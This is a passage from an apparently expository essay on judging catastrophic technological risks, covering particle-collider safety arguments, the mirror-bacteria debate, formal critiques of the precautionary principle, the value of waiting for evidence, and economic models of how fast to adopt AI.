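| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

A possible flaw in the argument behind a risk estimate hardly matters when the estimate is high, but it outweighs a tiny one. If the argument is worthless, we are left with roughly the prior we had before reading it. An argument with a one in a thousand chance of being worthless can therefore lower that prior by at most a factor of a thousand, however small the estimate.

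An error rate of one in a thousand may even be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them got as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but the CERN panel's calculation for RHIC had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of an error somewhere.

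In 2005, five years after RHIC started running, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the case for its safety. The argument had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected limit on the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the earlier limit. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* reports that later work in string theory also undermined Wilczek's reasons for ruling out black holes. These flaws don't mean that the danger was real, but experts had overlooked them when the decision was made.

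The best remedy is to have several arguments that don't depend on each other. By 2008, CERN was about to start the Large Hadron Collider, and the main fear was that it would make microscopic black holes. Its safety report that year drew on an analysis by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, who argued in three stages:

- Several theories predict that such black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
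- Black holes that didn't evaporate would probably keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays should already have made harmful ones if any could exist.
- Even stable black holes without a charge would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

If each stage had an independent one in a thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a billion. But a big enough mistake about black holes might undermine several stages at once. If the second stage had a one in ten chance of being wrong when the first was wrong, and the third had the same chance when both were wrong, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in 100,000.

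Giddings and Mangano wrote that there was no risk "of any significance whatsoever," without giving a probability. But in a talk at Oxford, Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues then asked what would make the new collider acceptable. Suppose the limit were 1,000 expected deaths out of a population of 6.5 billion, and only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality were wrong. The chance of disaster if the argument failed would still have to be below 0.15 percent. They knew of no good reason to assume a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the final word. CERN went ahead, and the collider has run for years without a catastrophe.

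The weak point in this analysis is the probability of a disaster if the argument failed, which Ord and colleagues admit people know very little about. A physicist might put it far below 0.15 percent, since several strange hypotheses would all have to be true. Ord and colleagues reject a low figure until someone justifies it, which places the burden of persuasion on CERN. That choice doesn't follow from the formula, though it may be right when the whole planet is at stake.

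Some critics thought the reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as risky. This answers the pencil example well, but someone still has to judge which mechanisms are plausible enough to count.

They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the estimated risk would still rise from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

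### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" parts and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It couldn't evolve from existing life, because evolution can't reverse all of a cell's molecules at once, so someone would have to build it. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports estimates that building one is 10 to 30 years away.

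Chemists briefly warned about mirror organisms in 1992, but few people took much notice. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the U.S. National Science Foundation, and making mirror bacteria became a favorite. John Glass, a biologist who attended, told Ornes that the group included no immunologist or specialist in infectious disease. Around the same time, the foundation Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biological risks. Esvelt became alarmed about mirror life and alerted other experts, who spent much of 2023 and 2024 trying to refute the claim that it would threaten human existence but couldn't. Several who had wanted to create mirror cells changed their minds.

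In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of natural bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Immune systems rely heavily on handedness to detect bacteria, so they might not respond properly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it, and it could live on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists said they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They opposed creating mirror organisms unless "compelling evidence" emerged that these would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and they asked funders and regulators not to support or permit attempts.

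This proposal sets out who has the burden of persuasion, the standard of proof and what the default should be, but it doesn't give a probability, which may not be necessary. Adamala and colleagues see little benefit in mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules in other ways. When the benefit is small and the possible harm is enormous, the probability of harm needed to justify not going ahead is close to zero, so people with very different priors can agree on that decision.

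Scientists disagree more about work with clearer benefits. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living mirror cell would be fairly simple. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently. He says mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and opposes a broad moratorium on early research. Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist in Texas, isn't sure mirror organisms would be dangerous and puts them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity.

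A demand for compelling evidence could amount to a permanent ban if the only way to get the evidence were to build a mirror bacterium, but some evidence can be gathered without building one. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, and laboratories could test how immune cells respond to mirror molecules. Skeptics point out that some sugars on ordinary cells come in both mirror-image forms and that the immune system recognizes both. A strong immune response to mirror molecules would be reassuring but would leave doubt about how a living, evolving bacterium would behave.

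International bodies have mostly supported the warning about mirror life. A UNESCO committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Ireland (2026) found no binding one in February 2026. That month, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) described few foreseeable benefits and a plausible risk of catastrophic harm. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that in March the UN's scientific advisers pointed out that laboratories had already built enzymes that copy mirror genetic material.

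The most concrete step came in July with the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and, in a footnote, includes the creation of mirror organisms in that category. Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their project might qualify, and an independent board reviews borderline cases. According to the policy, stopping privately funded work altogether would take further legislation. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, but its objection wasn't specifically about mirror life.

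*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting on laws and treaties now because they take so long. Gérard Escher, an adviser to the Swiss foundation GESDA, argued at a panel for a few narrow red lines instead of a sweeping global framework (GESDA, *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1*, 2026).

### What can be learned from disasters that didn't happen

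The good outcomes are weak evidence of how well people judged these risks, partly because nobody would have survived to review a decision that destroyed the world. Even without that problem, three gambles that each carried an outrageous 1 percent chance of ending the world would all turn out well 97 percent of the time.

The reasoning is easier to assess, since a bad argument is still bad even if nothing goes wrong. In the collider case, outsiders found mistakes that the official reviewers had missed, and the reviewers declared the risk acceptable when nobody had agreed on a limit beforehand. Kent wanted such limits set well in advance, after a debate that included experts with no stake in the experiment. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team try to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it objectively.

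The mirror-life group did something similar when it asked experts to refute its hypothesis. Some of its members were also arguing against their own former research goals, which makes their testimony more credible than a laboratory's defense of its own collider. But the foundation that funded much of the early work was already looking for catastrophic biological risks.

The cases also differ in what evidence people could get. Collider physicists could point to natural collisions, and genetic engineers could start with low-risk experiments and gradually move to riskier ones. Mirror bacteria have no natural version to observe. Researchers could start by making a weak mirror bacterium, but Adamala and colleagues think someone else could then fairly easily make a hardier one.

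If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, we may never find out whether it would have been harmless. Recombinant DNA is the only one of the four cases in which scientists could discover that their precautions had been too strict, because the rules let them continue some of the research.

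## Does the precautionary principle give a coherent rule?

The UNESCO committee that recommended a moratorium on mirror life was applying the *precautionary principle*, a family of rules that allow or require action against a serious threat before scientists have established that the threat is real. Supporters often cite the example of asbestos. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators disregarded such dangers for lack of scientific proof, and the proof often came too late to prevent severe harm.

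The two best-known versions of the precautionary principle are quite different. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists went further at the 1998 Wingspread conference. They wanted people to take precautions even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not fully established, and they wanted the proponent of an activity, not the public, to bear the burden of proof. They also called for an open and democratic process that examines every alternative, including doing nothing.

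Suppose a factory releases a chemical that may be killing fish, and a filter would cost $1 million. Under the Rio version, the owner can't refuse to install the filter just because nobody has proved the link, but can still argue that it costs too much for what it would achieve. Under the Wingspread version, the owner would have to show that the chemical is safe. The Wingspread statement doesn't set a standard of proof. Some critics assume it requires absolute certainty, which would stop nearly all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception and interprets the requirement as proving safety up to some threshold.

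### Rules for acting, for weighing evidence and for reaching a decision

The simplest candidate for a precautionary decision rule is *maximin*, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Another is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option with the smallest maximum shortfall from the best result people could have had. Neither rule needs probabilities, which makes both attractive for unprecedented technologies.

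The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has an example in which they give opposite advice. A lake seems to be dying, and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it. The iron would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the possible outcomes are:

| | Iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
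|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst outcome is −17 if they add iron and −12 if they don't. Under minimax regret, they should add the iron, because doing nothing when it would have worked leaves them 7 points worse off than they could have been, while adding it needlessly loses them only 5. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the precautionary choice. Defenders of minimax regret reply that their rule gives some weight to the benefits people would miss.

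Other writers treat the principle as a standard of evidence. Toxicologists, for example, usually set a limit for people by taking a dose that seems acceptable in animals and dividing it by 100. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram. The factor is only a margin of safety until better data arrive, so using it doesn't require believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as animals. A more radical proposal is to give evidence of danger more weight than evidence of safety. Critics object that this would distort people's beliefs in the long run.

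The principle can also be a procedure that settles who takes part in a decision, which alternatives they examine and who supplies the evidence. The Wingspread burden of proof is a rule of this kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal to share the burden. Anyone who wants to restrict an activity would have to offer some evidence that it might do serious harm, and the activity's proponent would have to supply information about it to win approval. This gives both sides a burden of production, but leaves open who loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

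Persson (2016), in *What are the core ideas behind the Precautionary Principle?*, compares several influential versions and concludes that their basic ideas have nothing to do with who must prove what. On this view, the principle is a list of four circumstances, each of which justifies more precaution than a cost-benefit analysis would recommend:

- The decision affects things that such analyses tend to undervalue, such as health and the environment.
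- The harm may be severe and irreversible, and people couldn't replace what they lost.
- Acting in time is at least as important as being right.
- Missing a real danger would be worse than raising a false alarm.

The list is useful, but the claim about the burden of proof is hard to accept. Persson quotes the Wingspread group's call for precaution but not its next sentence, which puts the burden of proof on the proponent. The last circumstance on the list is also a reason to act on weaker evidence of danger, which amounts to changing the standard of proof. Still, people can want extra precaution without wanting to shift the burden of proof. For example, a town might raise its flood defenses because it doesn't trust the forecasts, without asking anyone for proof.

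### When every option is dangerous

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, finds it sensible that regulators may act without decisive evidence of harm, as in the Rio version. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), he objects to a strong version that calls for regulation of any possible danger to people or the environment, however thin the evidence and however high the cost. Every option carries some possible risk, so this rule forbids all of them.

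*Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates the objection with greenhouse gases. If countries don't cut their emissions, climate change will probably contribute to many deaths. If they do, the economic and social changes might make many people worse off. Both are serious harms, so the strong version both requires and forbids the cuts.

Few supporters defend a version of the principle this strong. Most require the threat to be serious and supported by some evidence, and the dangers of acting and of refraining are rarely equal. But the objection shows that anyone who recommends a precaution has to ask what harm it could do.

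In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner narrows the principle to cases where caution seems clearly right. He recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome, if four conditions hold: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, people care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, the other options could have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic. Without such conditions, maximin can be absurd. It favors an option that yields 6 or 7 over one that yields 5 or 15, even if there is only a 1 percent chance of getting the 5.

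Mirror bacteria seem to meet all four conditions, since their benefits are small and scientists have described a credible way for them to do enormous harm. A new vaccine during an epidemic would probably fail the condition about gains, because people care a great deal about its possible benefits. Many other disputed technologies would probably fail it for the same reason. Gardiner's version therefore gives clear advice about mirror bacteria, but most of the harder cases need some other rule.

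Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, keeps the principle more general but requires precautions to be proportionate, which means meeting two requirements. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle must not recommend both for and against the same precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. Steel would first decide which harm to prevent, then set the standard of evidence for a threat as low as consistency allows.

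A rule against anything that could possibly cause a catastrophe would forbid both cutting greenhouse gas emissions and not cutting them. Regulators could instead count only catastrophes that have a scientifically plausible mechanism. If unchecked warming could plausibly cause a catastrophe and a gradual cut in emissions couldn't, the rule would favor the gradual cut. It would forbid very steep cuts if they could plausibly cause a famine. This is a good answer to Sunstein's objection, but people who disagree about what counts as a catastrophe will end up with different rules.

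Steel also argues from history that governments are biased toward delay, because the benefits of a harmful product often go to influential companies right away while the harm is uncertain or far off. He looked at supposed cases of excessive precaution and found that many involved no regulation and others only mild measures, such as an American warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. His review probably misses some useful products that were wrongly refused, because a product that never reached the market leaves little record. Even so, it is some evidence that regulators waited too long more often than they acted too soon.

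### Peterson's proof

In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson published a proof that the precautionary principle is incoherent as a decision rule. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out its four premises, which can't all be true:

- **Precaution.** If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other, provided that the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
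- **Trade-offs.** If an act becomes less likely to have a very good outcome and more likely to have a merely acceptable one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- **Dominance.** If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
- **Ordering.** People can rank all their options, and anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

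"Fatal" here means bad enough to trigger the principle. Peterson thinks the last three premises are reasonable and the first is so weak that every supporter of the principle must accept it. If he is right, the principle must be rejected.

The conflict is mainly between precaution and trade-offs. Suppose a mild pesticide would improve a country's harvest slightly, while a stronger one would improve it a lot but be more likely to cause mass poisoning. If trade-offs are allowed and the bigger harvest exactly makes up for the extra danger, the government should be indifferent between the two. But under precaution, it should prefer the mild pesticide if the stronger one is "sufficiently more likely" to cause mass poisoning.

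Boyer-Kassem objects that the proof assumes a complete list of possible outcomes, although precaution may matter most when nobody has one. The damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, for instance, came as a surprise. Boyer-Kassem also rejects the premise about trade-offs, because the point of the precautionary principle is that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can justify risking them.

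The remaining objection is that Peterson's precaution premise takes into account only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. In Boyer-Kassem's example, a team has to repair a leaking nuclear plant. Suppose one repair method has a 10 percent chance of killing the team through a single explosion, and the other could set off any one of four fatal explosions, each with a 4 percent chance. The second method is more dangerous, with a total risk of 16 percent, but under Peterson's premise the team should choose it because 4 percent is less than 10 percent.

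In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017), Peterson replied that he could deal with every objection. He answered the objection about the missing list of outcomes by saying that the proof depends only on whether someone with more information could rank the outcomes, not on what the decision maker knows. Boyer-Kassem largely accepted this answer in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). Peterson also thought it better to treat the four explosions as one outcome, which reverses the recommendation. Boyer-Kassem asked what justifies combining them, since the fatal outcomes in other examples might not be identical.

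On trade-offs, Peterson conceded that the idea behind the premise is "at odds with the precautionary principle." Boyer-Kassem therefore thinks the proof only shows how the principle differs from cost-benefit analysis. This seems right, because someone who refuses to trade catastrophic risks against ordinary benefits doesn't contradict themselves. But the proof is a problem for the many supporters who want to allow some trade-offs.

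Defenders of the precautionary principle can't escape Peterson's contradiction by saying that catastrophes and ordinary benefits are too different to compare. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves a similar contradiction without assuming that people can rank all their options. It follows almost immediately from a single pair of options in which the riskier one is acceptable despite being sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anyone who accepts even one such risk for the sake of a benefit therefore has to give up Peterson's version of precaution.

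Peterson himself would keep the principle as a guide to belief. *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* describes his alternative, in which officials prefer false alarms to missed dangers and consider the views of all experts. This avoids the contradiction, but officials still need a rule for acting on what they believe.

### Small risks that add up

In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) says he thinks nearly everyone accepts some trade-offs. For example, most people support AI research despite warnings of catastrophe because they expect it to reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnoses. A supporter of the principle who accepts trade-offs might try to save it by ignoring small risks, or small differences in risk, but Stefánsson shows that both approaches cause problems.

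Stefánsson's proof needs only a ranking of likelihoods, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose a government has three options and ignores any difference of less than 0.1 percentage points in the chance of a catastrophe.

| Option | Chance of catastrophe | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10% | Moderate |
| B | 0.16% | Large |
| C | 0.22% | Enormous |

The government prefers B to A because the benefit is larger and the difference in risk is too small to count. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But C is 0.12 points riskier than A, which is enough to trigger the principle, so the government also prefers A to C. Whichever option it chooses, it prefers another. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap, from A to B, B to C and C back to A, leaving it with its original option and less money.

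A fixed ceiling avoids this circle, but it can allow a combined risk above the ceiling. Suppose the government refuses anything with more than a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. It approves a chemical with a 0.06 percent chance, and later approves another with the same risk. Together they have a chance of almost 0.12 percent, even if they don't interact. To avoid this, Stefánsson writes, a regulator would have to consider every chemical it will ever review at the same time.

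The regulator in the earlier worked example also had a threshold of 0.1 percent, but doesn't have this problem, because that threshold was the benefit divided by the harm. Two equally useful chemicals bring twice the benefit, so the threshold for the pair is 0.2 percent, while a fixed ceiling stays at 0.1 percent whatever the benefit.

Boyer-Kassem's *Comment* (2019) has since questioned how widely these results apply, using the theory of how groups combine their members' judgments. Stefánsson accepts that the results don't apply when nobody can say which outcomes are more likely than others. Supporters of the principle can also avoid the results by rejecting all trade-offs, but Stefánsson finds that too implausible to take seriously.

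### Ruin and expected value

In a 2014 paper on genetically modified organisms, the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb and four co-authors argued that cost-benefit analysis works for losses people can recover from, but not for irreversible ruin. Taking a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity may seem acceptable once, but if people take 1,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and no number of earlier successes can make up for it. Taleb and his co-authors would put the burden of proof on the proponent and require near-certainty that the act is safe, but only if the harm could spread around the world. They think nuclear power carries mostly local risks that ordinary methods can handle, while genetically modified crops could cause ruin.

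This is a good reason to add up risks over many decisions, as the example of the two chemicals also suggests. It doesn't show that a single small risk is unacceptable. Ten risks of 0.1 percent give about a 1 percent chance of ruin, but if the first risk were 0.1 percent and each later risk were half as large as the one before, the total would stay below 0.2 percent no matter how many risks people took. Refusing a technology can also increase the chance of ruin, for example if the technology would have stopped a pandemic.

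Persson mentions that insurance companies supposedly follow a similar rule, maximizing expected profit as long as bankruptcy isn't possible. No insurer could follow this literally, since a long enough series of disasters could bankrupt any of them. An insurer can only keep the chance of bankruptcy very low, and it has to decide how low.

The essayist Brian Tomasik argues that expected value already supports caution about new technologies, so neither side needs a heavier burden of proof. In the worked example, a 1 percent chance of harm makes the expected harm ten times the benefit, so the regulator refuses permission without any special rule against new products.

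The same calculation can favor a dangerous technology. Suppose the product has a 2 percent chance of preventing a disaster as large as the one it might cause. The expected harm is still ten times the ordinary benefit, but the product now prevents an expected harm of 20 times that benefit, so the regulator should permit it. An official who asked only whether the company had proved its product safe would refuse, leaving people in more danger.

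Hansson objects to relying on expected value when the probabilities are unreliable, because doing so treats the world like a casino where everyone knows the odds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that analysts often ignore small chances of catastrophe, pay too much attention to immediate costs and underestimate the wider effects of a disaster. Expected value could still be the right standard despite these mistakes, but an agency that tries to follow it may be less cautious than it should be. A precautionary rule could then bring the agency's decisions closer to what a correct calculation would recommend.

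### Which versions survive?

The Rio version is coherent because it rules out only one bad argument, that regulation should wait for conclusive proof of harm. Sunstein calls such weak versions trivial because, he says, nobody demands absolute proof before acting. That seems too harsh, since people have often opposed regulation on the ground that nobody had conclusively proved a link to harm. But a regulator who accepts the Rio version still has to decide how much evidence is enough and what action to take.

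An absolute ban on catastrophic risks is also coherent, provided that at least one option carries no such risk. Its supporters must be willing to give up any benefit to avoid a non-negligible risk of catastrophe. Gardiner's version requires this only when people care little about the benefit, which makes it far more plausible but also much narrower.

A fixed ceiling can work if it applies to all decisions together. An agency that accepts a total risk of 0.1 percent and expects to approve 100 chemicals could allow each a risk of 0.001 percent. But it would have to guess how many applications are coming, and it might refuse a chemical with a risk of 0.002 percent that would do more good than the other 99 combined.

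The most promising version may be one that Stewart considers, in which people weigh trade-offs first and apply precaution only to the options that remain. In the earlier case, the regulator's priors run from 0.01 to 17 percent, on both sides of a 0.1 percent threshold, so neither permitting nor prohibiting the technology is best under every prior, and both options remain. The regulator then uses maximin to choose between them, and prohibits the technology if permitting it has the worse possible outcome. If new evidence brings the whole range below 0.1 percent, permitting the technology is the only option left, and precaution no longer affects the choice.

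In this example, the rule has the same effect as making prohibition the default and giving the developer the burden of persuasion. It allows trade-offs when the evidence is good enough to settle them, and it gives a reason to put the burden on the developer when the evidence isn't. But one pessimistic prior can be enough to keep a technology off the market, so people will argue about whose priors belong in the range. If the regulator includes a prior for every fear anyone can describe, hardly any developer will be able to meet the burden.

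## When is it worth waiting for more evidence?

A regulator who aims only to maximize expected value can have good reason to refuse a product that looks beneficial on balance, because the decision can often wait until people know more.

Suppose a product would bring a benefit of 1 in each of two periods but has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 15. Approving it now has an expected value of 2 − 1.5, or 0.5, which is better than a permanent ban. But suppose researchers will find out during the first period whether the product is harmful. A regulator that waits, and then approves the product only if it is safe, has a 90 percent chance of gaining a benefit of 1, so waiting has an expected value of 0.9. Compared with approving now, waiting gives up one period of benefits if the product is safe, which lowers the expected value by 0.9, but avoids a net loss of 13 if it is harmful,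 which raises the expected value by 1.3.

If the choice were now or never, the decision threshold would be the benefit divided by the harm, 2/15, or about 13 percent. When waiting would reveal the truth, approving a product with a probability p of harm is better only if

2 − 15p > 1 − p

so p has to be below 1/14, or about 7 percent. The product in the example falls between the two thresholds. The regulator should postpone it even without disliking risk or following any precautionary rule.

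### When waiting doesn't pay

The answer changes if the harm is reversible or if the delay produces no evidence.

| Situation | Approve now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| People can undo the harm at no cost | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| The truth emerges only through use | 0.5 | 0 |

If people can undo the harm, the regulator can approve the product, learn the truth and withdraw it before the second period if necessary. Few harms are that easy to repair, but waiting is better only if the repair would cost more than 10. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that any loss is irreversible in some sense, because time doesn't run backward. The regulator can avoid this problem by asking how much a repair would cost.

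If the regulator learns nothing by waiting, the chance of harm is still 10 percent in the second period, when only one period of benefits is left. Approving the product then would have an expected value of 1 − 1.5, or −0.5, so the regulator would never approve it. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, also makes the point that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

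If the truth emerges only through use, a small trial may be best. Suppose that the company first sells the product to 5 percent of its customers, that this reveals the truth, and that any loss is proportional to the number of customers. The trial then has an expected value of 0.88, nearly as good as learning the truth without any use. But if even a few users could set off the whole loss, the trial would carry the full risk for a twentieth of the first period's benefit, and its expected value would be −0.45. A trial therefore makes sense for a pill that might damage its users' livers, but not for an organism that might spread worldwide by itself.

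### The value of keeping an option open

Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied the same problem for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. If developing a wilderness is irreversible and people may later learn how valuable it is, preserving it has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. They called this *quasi-option value*. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Both results hold for a society that is indifferent to risk.

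It is easy to misuse quasi-option value by treating any chance to learn as a reason to wait. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the exact rule, which is to go ahead now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value

The net present value is the expected value of going ahead now instead of never. The quasi-option value is what learning adds if the regulator waits, and the simple option value is what the regulator could gain by approving the product later without having learned anything. In the example, the net present value is 0.5, the quasi-option value is 0.9 and the simple option value is zero. The regulator should wait because the two option values together exceed the net present value. If the chance of harm were 5 percent, the net present value would be 1.25, the quasi-option value 0.70 and the simple option value 0.25. The two option values would then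 total only 0.95, so the regulator should approve the product immediately, even though there is still something to learn.

### Does the prospect of learning always justify caution?

Often the decision is how much of something to use, such as a pesticide or a fuel. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) model a good that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on how much people have consumed over two periods. They compare two societies that have the same beliefs today, but one expects its scientists to learn more before the second period, and they ask whether that society should consume less now.

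There are two opposing effects. Better science will let the society adjust its consumption to the danger, which makes it better off on average, so it has less reason to hold back today. But its future exposure will also vary more, because it will consume a lot after good news and little after bad news. A society that likes to have a cushion against an uncertain future will consume less today for this reason. If v is the utility of consumption in the second period, the second effect is stronger only if

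−v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′)

The left side measures *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future becomes more uncertain, and the right side is twice the society's risk aversion.

This condition is demanding. In one standard family of utility functions, only people who would accept a coin toss that either doubles or halves their wealth meet it. People more risk-averse than that should consume more of the suspect good today if they expect better science, which is the opposite of what the precautionary principle seems to recommend. Gollier and colleagues show that for utility functions outside a somewhat broader family, expecting better science can either raise or lower how much people should consume today, depending on the risk and on what scientists learn.

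Irreversibility adds a reason for caution. In one simulation, the society meets the condition, and better information lowers its consumption today from 10 to 4. If the society also can't remove the toxic substance faster than it decays, consumption falls below 2. For a more risk-averse society, the two considerations conflict, and better information can raise or lower consumption.

Precaution can also be irreversible. The economist Charles Kolstad pointed out that a country that builds pollution controls can't instantly get its investment back if it learns that the pollution was harmless. The economists Gollier and Treich later wrote that the case for preserving flexibility under uncertainty has a "weak economic basis" because other effects can outweigh it.

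This means that "we will soon know more" is a poor general argument for cutting back on something people can use in larger or smaller amounts. The answer stays the same in the two-period example, where the regulator is indifferent to risk and must approve the whole product or none of it.

### How fast to adopt AI

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply learning by waiting to a whole economy. In their model, productivity grows faster with a new technology, such as generative AI, than with the one it replaces, but the new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries can't switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly, starting with the industries where it could do the least damage,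 and usually to speed up once people are fairly sure it is safe.

Their illustration starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster will happen, which would take 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3 percent after 40. Half of the industries using the new technology couldn't switch back to the old one. If the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 percent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

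When the possible damage is large, a more promising technology deserves a slower start. One reason is that the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. Another is that when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie in the future, so a short delay loses little of their total value. In industries where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, faster growth favors faster adoption.

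Companies adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each industry according to the harm companies ignore. If that is impractical, a government could forbid its use in the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

They also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however few industries use the technology, on the grounds that people can recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much this assumption matters. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of potential users who have adopted it, so people learn nothing about the harm if nobody uses the technology.

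Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and a harmful technology does damage of 5 per period. Ignoring discounting, a regulator who expected to learn nothing would permit the technology only if the chance of harm was below 20 percent. If the regulator will learn after one period whether the technology is harmful, and can then withdraw it, full adoption is worthwhile even at 25 percent. The first period has an expected value of −0.25, but the second has an expected value of 0.75, because the regulator will keep the technology only if it is safe.

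If the first users can't give the technology up, the best level of adoption in the first period is as follows:

| Chance of harm | Regulator expects to learn nothing | Regulator learns through use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Everyone | Everyone |
| 15% | Everyone | 71% of users |
| 21% | Nobody | 47% of users |
| 25% | Nobody | Nobody |

The prospect of learning through use can therefore slow down an optimistic regulator and speed up a slightly pessimistic one. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary for general readers, says the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when people can learn about harms only in the real world. This claim is right for technologies a regulator can withdraw, but too strong for those it can't.

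The case for learning through use is also strongest for familiar kinds of harm. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which earlier information technology also caused. People can notice such harms while they are still small, whereas the first clear evidence of an unprecedented catastrophe might be the catastrophe itself. However, laboratory tests are better at showing whether a machine will overheat than how people will respond to a technology, such as whether students will stop studying.

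### Trials and speed limits

Two papers from 2026 look for rules that let a regulator learn from use while limiting the damage. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that when the risk is uncertain enough, a regulator should first let a limited number of people use an AI system, then use the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

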